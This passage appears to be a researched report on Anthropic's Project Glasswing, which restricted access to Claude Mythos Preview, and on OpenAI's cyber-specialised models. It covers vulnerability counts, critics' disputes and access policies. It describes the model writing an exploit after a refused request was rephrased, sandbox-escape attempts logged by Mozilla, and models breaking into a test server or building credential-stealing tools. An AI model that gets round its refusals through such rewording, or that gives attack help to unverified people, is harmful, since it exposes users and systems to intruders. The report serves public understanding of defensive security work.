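Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source groups. $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Individual maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. The donations were small compared with the credits, even though open-source maintainers would have to deal with many of the flaws found using the credits.

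Partners were to share information and good practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

### The case for starting with large vendors

It makes sense to give a scarce tool like Mythos Preview first to the people who can repair the most widely used code. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects hospitals and town councils outside Glasswing. A hospital with access to the model might find the same flaw but could not change Windows itself.

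Schneier and Lie agreed that starting with these vendors was sensible, and gave another reason. Language models work best on software like that in their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. An attacker with a comparable model would probably do best against the same programs, so their makers most urgently needed to patch them.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He thought time was short because downloadable models might match the best closed ones at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware gang could use them. On launch day, the independent developer Willison (2026) titled a blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary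 to me*.

A small group is also easier to supervise, but still carries risks. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems.

### Industrial firms and smaller banks

The argument for admitting large vendors is weaker for specialised software. Schneier and Lie pointed out that Mythos Preview is probably least able to find flaws on its own in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, which are unlike most of its training data. But an attacker who knows such a system well could supply the expertise the model lacks. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to admit control-systems engineers, medical device specialists and academic researchers, because 50 companies could not replace the knowledge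 of the whole research community. Admitting more people would have made the group harder to supervise, and they did not discuss how to manage the extra risk.

Companies that make or run operational technology also complained. These industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Four people familiar with private discussions described the industry's frustration in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). One of them said that the people deciding on the first group "weren't thinking in those terms". Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control equipment in several parts of American infrastructure, so the companies had reason to worry.

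It is less clear how much early access would have helped utilities. They often can't shut down equipment to install a fix, and they depend on the manufacturer to write one. Admitting the manufacturers first would probably have done more good than admitting each water company. Mythos Preview also failed to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated industrial network, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial controls.

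JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that community and regional banks relied on partners like it to warn them about flaws in the software they all used. Confidentiality terms hindered these warnings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

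Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that in mid-May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners they could generally share findings, tools and code outside the programme. They could share them with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers or the press, provided they followed responsible disclosure. Anthropic said it had never had a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them.

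That fear was reasonable, because a list of a bank's unfixed flaws would be very useful to a thief. But Anthropic could have protected those details from the start while allowing partners to warn others about flaws in shared software. The new terms also let each partner decide whether to share, so a small bank still depended on the goodwill of a much larger competitor.

### Two months of waiting abroad

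All the named launch partners were American. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that within ten days of the launch, Indian payment companies including Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing Anthropic to let them test their systems. On 1 June, nearly two months after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU agency to get the model.

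Anthropic had tried to expand access sooner, but at the end of April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to concerns about security and computing power. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government.

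Five weeks later, Anthropic expanded the project well beyond that plan. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join. Anthropic said the expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with partners, maintainers and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By Anthropic's count, the first group had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

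The new group filled some of the gaps critics had pointed out. It covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name them, but Capital Brief relayed a Financial Times report that they included NATO, ENISA, Samsung, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the login company Okta. The listed countries were in Europe, Asia and the Pacific, plus Canada, with none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further.

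### What the 100-million-people test favours

Anthropic also gave a clearer criterion in June, when it estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This measures how many people depend on an organisation's code, so it doesn't automatically favour rich companies. A library maintained by one volunteer could pass if enough other programs used it, as the XZ Utils backdoor showed.

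The criterion would exclude nearly every individual hospital, town or regional bank. Their software suppliers might qualify, but suppliers can't fix a customer's badly configured network or install the customer's updates. Anthropic also didn't explain how it made its estimates or which partners fell below the threshold, so a rejected applicant would have found it hard to contest the decision.

Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even after the expansion, the programme's two hundred organisations were at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic would not yet release the model generally because doing so safely required safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had built. These safeguards would have to stop attackers without stopping defenders who make similar requests. In the meantime,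 Anthropic offered its public scanner, Claude Security, and gave trusted security teams who asked the tools it had developed to help partners find flaws. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a tier of its broader Cyber Verification Program.

### Rivals and the right to choose

Google could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser before smaller browser makers had access, and CrowdStrike had access that many smaller security companies lacked. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, that such a head start could leave rivals' products more exposed once similar models became public. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not among the named partners, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which organizations counted as critical.

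Singh went further and warned that Glasswing might break American antitrust law because competitors were exchanging technical information or jointly excluding others. The second charge seems weaker because it depends on the partners having agreed whom to exclude, and Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself. Information sharing is a more realistic concern, although companies have good reasons to tell each other about flaws in software they all use. Singh suggested that Anthropic and its partners could ask the Justice Department for a formal opinion, as medical suppliers did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the department could limit what they shared and how long access stayed exclusive.

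Schneier and Lie were more troubled that a private company was choosing at all. They believed Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but it was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or power grid, people with no say in the decision would suffer. They called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

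Anthropic partly agreed. It had briefed US officials before the launch, including those at the cybersecurity agency CISA, and suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such work. It set no date for that and kept the power to choose users until June, when a US government order gave officials a role in approving them. In April, OpenAI instead offered its own cyber model to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

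### Danger, scarce computing power or publicity?

Some critics doubted that danger was the real reason for the limit. In a note to investors, OpenAI argued that Anthropic might have limited the release because it was short of computing power, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI estimated its own 2025 computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. Anthropic disputed the argument, and OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look short of capacity. Anthropic also quadrupled the number of organisations with access within eight weeks, which makes a shortage a less likely explanation, though one could have eased in that time.

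Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, described Anthropic's method as "scare, hype, release". He noted that some of Anthropic's leaders had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, and the large-scale harm it had warned about did not follow. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the Mythos announcement "was a PR success, if nothing else". He said many colleagues saw the model as roughly what they had expected, but still thought every defender should take it seriously.

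The comparison with GPT-2 has limits. OpenAI was worried in 2019 about what people might do with convincing fake text, while Anthropic could point to flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed, and a government institute had tested its model. Anthropic did much of what one would expect from a company worried about misuse, such as vetting users, monitoring their requests and planning stronger safeguards for its next public model. It also gained a great deal of attention, and some of the world's largest companies were likely to become paying customers once the credits ran out. The danger was probably a real reason for the restriction, but Anthropic had little commercial reason to play the danger down.

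## What Glasswing partners found and what critics disputed

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and roughly 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It said that most partners had each found hundreds in their own software, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

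The total is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say who had rated the flaws, and companies use different scales. Anthropic also credited the 10,000 to the partners in one sentence and to itself and the partners in another. If the second version is right, the total could include open-source findings that only the model had rated as serious. Some partners published their own accounts, which give more detail about what the model did and where it failed.

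### Cloudflare's many narrow searches

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of internet applications, ran the model on more than 50 of its code repositories, including open-source projects it depends on and the software that handles its customers' traffic. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) gives no totals or error rates but explains the method in detail.

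In their first attempts, with earlier models, Cloudflare's engineers pointed an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asked it to find vulnerabilities. The agent found some, but it pursued one idea at a time. Cloudflare estimated that a single session on 100,000 lines of code could usefully cover about 0.1% of the places worth checking before the model's context window filled up and it began to lose earlier findings.

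Cloudflare built a harness that split up the work. One agent read the repository and described its structure, including where outside data enters. About 50 "hunters" then worked at once, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code, and each able to compile and run test programs. A separate agent tried to disprove every finding and could not report new ones. After merging duplicates, the system checked whether an attacker's input could reach each confirmed flaw in shared code in the programs that used that code. Cloudflare thinks this check matters most.

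False positives were still a problem, especially in C and C++ code. Models asked to find bugs tend to report some even when there are none, and they hedge with words like "possibly". Mythos Preview did better because it often supplied a working proof.

The model also refused some legitimate requests, but inconsistently. In one case it declined to study a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another it confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit until someone rephrased the request. Glasswing partners had a version without the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, and Cloudflare concluded that the model's own refusals were too erratic to prevent misuse. Cloudflare also let the model write patches, a few of which fixed the original bug but broke something else.

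### Mozilla's 271 Firefox bugs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has the most detailed results, though Anthropic listed it among outside testers and did not name it as a launch partner. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number". Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

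Mozilla had tried using older models to read risky code, but they raised too many false alarms. Its new harness, built on top of its fuzzing systems, made the model write and run a test for each suspected bug. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file. One copy found that a web page could overflow a 16-bit number by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, a bug fuzzers had missed for years. Two of the other published bugs were 15 and 20 years old.

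Mozilla usually bases a "high" rating on the type of crash and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the bug, so the rating does not mean that anyone has built an attack. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, so an attacker would normally need to combine several flaws. Some of the published bugs allow an escape from that sandbox, but only for an attacker who has already taken over the process inside it.

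Mozilla's logs also showed the model trying many times, without success, to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the template objects from which other objects in a program inherit their behaviour. Human researchers had previously escaped this way, and Mozilla had responded by freezing prototypes by default.

Anthropic pointed out that the 271 flaws were more than ten times the 22 found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison gives the newer model too much credit, because Mozilla built its harness between the two efforts. Mozilla attributes the improvement to better models and better harnesses together, and it had already found "an impressive amount" of unknown flaws by running Opus 4.6 in the new harness. It did not publish how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found in the same setup, so the newer model's share of the improvement is unknown.

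More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Few open-source projects could assemble a team of that size.

### Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and others

Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products. On 13 May it published 26 CVEs covering 75 flaws, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a usual month, according to *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026). Nobody was known to be exploiting the flaws. They can't all be attributed to Mythos Preview, because the company also used Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Klarich, its chief product officer, credited AI with most, but not all, of the findings.

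Palo Alto Networks is one of the few partners that have given an error rate. Klarich said in Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) that about 30% of findings were false positives on average, though the rate varied widely with the information the models received. If AI had found all 75 flaws, it would also have produced about 32 false reports, which a large security company can handle easily. Klarich was most impressed that the models could combine minor flaws into a serious one. He also said the company had spent "a tremendous amount of time" on its harness.

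flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto defenders guide refutes Mythos claim* disputes the count. Klarich had said that it excluded products from CyberArk, a company that Palo Alto Networks had acquired, but three of the CVEs were for a product line that came with CyberArk. The objection is fair but makes little difference, since the remaining 23 are still more than four times the usual number.

The evidence from other companies is thinner. Anthropic wrote that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and quoted Microsoft as expecting its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time", but gave no count for either. Microsoft reported that MDASH, its own system of more than 100 specialised agents, had found 16 of the flaws in its May patches. Four were critical and let an outsider run code without logging in. But OffSeq's *Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks Find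 Many Vulnerabilities by Using AI* does not connect MDASH with Mythos Preview, so these may not be Glasswing results.

Cisco published a specification of its evaluation system, which other defenders can use to build their own. The model helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer by someone who had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

### How Anthropic got to 3,900

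Separately from its partners, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the scans had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had carefully checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic assumed that the same 62.4% would hold for all 6,202, which gives about 3,870 high or critical vulnerabilities, or "nearly 3,900".

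The estimate assumes that the 1,752 checked findings resemble the other 4,450, but Anthropic does not say that it chose the checked findings at random. If reviewers began with the most convincing ones, the rest will contain a smaller share of serious flaws and the estimate will be too high. Anthropic also counts duplicates as real, so the estimate may include some bugs twice. The 1,094 confirmed flaws are much firmer evidence, and that is a large number for a few months' work.

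The same figures show that more than a third of the findings the model rated as serious were either false or less severe than rated, so a total based on the model's ratings alone should be cut by about that much.

One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It let an attacker forge certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. Anthropic has since disclosed a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and become an administrator. Neither flaw is a memory error. Anthropic's February search with Opus 4.6 looked only for memory corruption, so this scan is better evidence that Claude can find logic flaws.

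### More reports than maintainers can fix

Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers. They had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them, because a reviewer must first reproduce each bug, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. It skipped this review when maintainers asked for findings immediately, and had sent them 1,129 unchecked reports of flaws of all severities.

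Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design fixes. Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That figure may understate the delay, because an average of this kind normally covers only finished patches and leaves out bugs still waiting for one.

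Companies, which didn't have to persuade volunteers to do the work, patched their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security opened to all Enterprise customers, they used it and the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's later totals cover every severity level, so the right baseline is the all-severity count on its dashboard on 22 May.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
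|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number without one tripled, because Anthropic sent new reports much faster than maintainers could deal with them. (The November figures include findings by other Claude models, and Anthropic had by then removed many duplicates from its count of reports.)

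By November, the 90-day period could no longer explain most of the backlog. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by that date would have gone at least 164 days without a known patch. Duplicates and unannounced fixes would reduce this number, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

Review was also a bottleneck. By November the security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Only 1,862 of the reports that maintainers received had gone through the firms. The other 3,225 came straight from Anthropic without that independent check and may include false positives. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports.

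When Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion in June, it promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. In August, it followed with $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These organisations can use the credits to have Claude draft patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each patch is safe to accept.

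### Schneier's complaint and an audit of the ledger

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was much less enthusiastic in June than he had been in April. He complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also called the common belief that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true".

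Anthropic had good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, but less reason to withhold statistics such as each partner's false positive rate, which would not have exposed anyone. But Schneier's claim about other models also needs evidence. One reader pointed out in a comment under his post that, while the data remained secret, Schneier could not rule out that Anthropic's model was better.

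Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, and adds details once the disclosure period ends. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger about five months into the project and found figures that did not match (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). For instance, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

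Garrity's most useful comparison covers findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This gap is bigger than the one the outside firms had found in May. Maintainers may have their own reasons to play down flaws in their software, but they also know best how people use it.

He also doubted Anthropic's true positive rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker because a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone else has already reported the bug or when an edit to the details produces a new hash. Anthropic has since expanded the ledger from 2,736 entries to 7,349, which suggests that slow record-keeping caused part of the mismatch.

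### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptic among maintainers is Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations. The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project offered him access to Mythos Preview. After weeks of delay, he agreed to let someone else run the scan and send him the results.

The report arrived in May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg praised the report's explanations and the roughly 20 other bugs it described. But AISLE, OpenAI's Codex Security and another AI tool had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes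 for perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

Stenberg acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry attributed the result more to curl's strong security than to any weakness in the model.

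Later events make that defence less convincing. In June, curl's developers fixed 18 vulnerabilities found in a community effort after the scan, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In October, Stenberg announced fixes for 22 more, including one that the project rated high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. Curl clearly still had vulnerabilities to find in May. But one person ran the May scan, while many researchers using many tools spent months on the later work, so the difference may be due more to effort than to the models.

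Even good reports take up maintainers' time. In early June curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, wrote that a "tsunami of high quality vulnerability reports" had left him swamped.

### Small models with the right page open

The most widely cited technical challenge came from AISLE, which sells a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had featured in its announcement and gave it to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download.

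One test used a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort gave eight models the faulty function and told them that it handled login data from the network and that the data's length came from the incoming message. All eight found the overflow. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $25 per million for Mythos Preview's input alone.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. OpenBSD did not check whether the start of a reported range was too low. Its method of comparing two numbers also fails when they are about two billion apart, so an attacker could choose a number that passed two tests that no number should pass together. The system then emptied a list and tried to write to an entry that no longer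 existed, which crashed the machine. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified this whole sequence in one attempt. Another, Qwen3 32B, had done well on FreeBSD but classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

The security company Vidoc ran a similar test with larger public models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

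Critics, including Schneier and Marcus, cited AISLE's experiment as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models AISLE tested received a great deal of help, including directions on which code to examine and hints about the flaw. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

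The objection matters because Fort's test left out most of the work. A model searching a whole operating system has to choose which of many thousands of functions to study and dismiss all the code that looks suspicious but is fine. It may also have to read distant parts of the code to learn whether an attacker controls a value.

Small models did badly at that last task in AISLE's own follow-up test. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after the patch, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them faulty, a model with those error rates would find all 10 and raise about 6,660 false alarms. Real code would probably produce fewer, because most sound functions look less like faulty ones than a freshly patched function does, but even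 a tenth as many false alarms would make the tool unusable for a maintainer.

Fort reasonably replies that the harness can do much of this work by splitting the code into pieces, giving each piece to a cheap model with the necessary context, and running further checks to remove false alarms. Cloudflare's harness did something similar for Mythos Preview, so it would be unfair to credit the model alone for those results. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort added that AISLE's complete system matches and sometimes beats Mythos Preview at finding real zero-days. AISLE's record in OpenSSL and curl makes this claim believable, but Fort compiled the comparison himself, and the small-model experiment does not test it.

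Cloudflare has better evidence than either side because it ran other leading models through the same harness on the same real code. Those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs. They could describe a flaw well but usually failed to combine it with others into a working attack. Klarich thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was also restricted, was about as powerful as Mythos Preview.

Even Fort's results point to the same difference. The full FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow had room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this when Fort described the problem to them, although some suggested other approaches that nobody tested. Critics were right that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to start finding serious bugs, and Anthropic recommended public models for that. Anthropic's stronger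 case for restricting Mythos Preview was the model's ability to turn those bugs into attacks, which most partners' totals did not measure.

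## OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and its successors, from April 2026

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general-purpose GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations for Project Glasswing. OpenAI wanted to admit anyone who could show they were a legitimate defender, but it started with a small group and tightened its rules for the strongest models as the models improved.

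### Fewer refusals, and programs without source code

Public models often refuse requests to demonstrate an attack because the requests look much the same whether they come from a hired tester or a thief. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse fewer of these requests from people doing legitimate work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that the model could help with binary reverse engineering.

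A compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of numerical instructions for the processor, and usually discards the programmer's comments and most of the names that explain what each part is for. Reverse engineering means studying the binary to work out what the program does.

Suppose a hospital accountant opens an email attachment that is supposed to be an invoice viewer, and the hospital's security analyst wants to know what it did. The analyst has the file but no source code. A disassembler can list the program's instructions, but there may be many thousands of them, and each does very little, such as copying a number or jumping to another line. A model could read the list and work out that the program collects saved passwords and sends them to a particular internet address. The analyst could then block the address, look for the same file on other computers and reset the stolen passwords.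 A more cautious model might refuse to help, because it would have to explain in detail how a password-stealing program works.

Attackers can use the same skill to look for flaws in closed-source commercial software. Keeping the source code secret never fully protected such software, but it did slow the search.

OpenAI called binary reverse engineering a new capability but gave no test scores for GPT-5.4-Cyber, so it is hard to tell how much skill the fine-tuning added. Three weeks later, OpenAI listed the same task among those ordinary GPT-5.5 would do for approved users, which suggests the fine-tuning did more to reduce refusals than to add skill.

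### Verification instead of an invited list

OpenAI distributed the model through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had launched on 5 February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). According to Willison (2026), who found the April announcement "difficult to follow", individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, processed by Persona. Approved users then got fewer refusals from OpenAI's existing models.

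In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, but it reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. Members had to request the model and provide further proof that they were defenders, and OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned of limits for customers with zero data retention, whose requests it does not keep, because it would be less likely to notice misuse.

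Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had "signed up to support these efforts". Eight were banks or investment firms: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. The other nine were Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, Nvidia, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI did not say which of them had GPT-5.4-Cyber, but it said it had given the model to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute.

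The list included far more banks than Glasswing's, which named one, but most of the companies on it were still very large. OpenAI had committed $10 million in credits to help smaller teams use its models. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which check the outside code that programs depend on, and the security research firms Calif and Trail of Bits.

OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. This would avoid one of the main weaknesses of Glasswing, where a small hospital supplier or an independent researcher needed Anthropic to think of including them. Published criteria also give rejected applicants a basis for appeal.

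But an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, and a bigger group has more accounts to steal. Suppose each approved account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in the wrong hands. The chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 accounts and about 95% with 3,000. The real difference is smaller, since each Glasswing member has many employees who could misuse or lose their access, and outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview within weeks anyway. Still, broad access is much easier to justify when the model can do little more than one already sold to the public.

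### GPT-5.5-Cyber: permission before skill

On 7 May, OpenAI released its next cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that the company trained the model mainly to be more permissive, and that the preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" beyond GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every test, and advised most defenders to use GPT-5.5 with trusted access instead.

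OpenAI showed the difference with a known flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites, that lets an outsider run code on the server. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool to check which versions were vulnerable. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 built a small vulnerable server, an exploit to try on it and instructions, but it refused to try the exploit on a live website. Given the same request, GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into OpenAI's test server and returned details of the server's operating system.

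A penetration tester needs that last step to prove to a client that an attack works. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block approved users from stealing passwords, deploying malware, hiding in a system or breaking into other people's computers. Break-ins are the hardest of these to block, because a web address does not show whether its owner has agreed to a test, so OpenAI relied on stronger identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved uses. From 1 June, individuals with access to its most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a login.

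An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June was modestly more skilled. It reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in CyberGym, up from 81.8% for the May preview, according to CyberMaterial. OpenAI gave the update to only about 30 partners at first, fewer than Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing on its first day. OpenAI said it was talking with the US government about the model and future releases.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber and the two Daybreak tiers

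OpenAI released the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after delaying it at the US government's request. A restricted version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, followed on 10 August. By then OpenAI had grouped its security tools and access programmes under the name Daybreak, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to May. It now divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue was for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red was for exploit development and simulated attacks, and included the cyber models.

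OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

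Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removed only one of OpenAI's two restrictions. It removed the screening of requests by a separate system, but the model itself was still trained to refuse some of them. The test also consisted of the kind of request that Blue was not meant for, so it doesn't show how much Blue helped with everyday defence. A completed request also isn't necessarily answered well.

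One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a Mac program that would bypass the system's password store and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could also use it to get into someone's accounts. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft as something it would still block. Whether GPT-5.6-Cyber would help depended much more on whether the person asking had permission.

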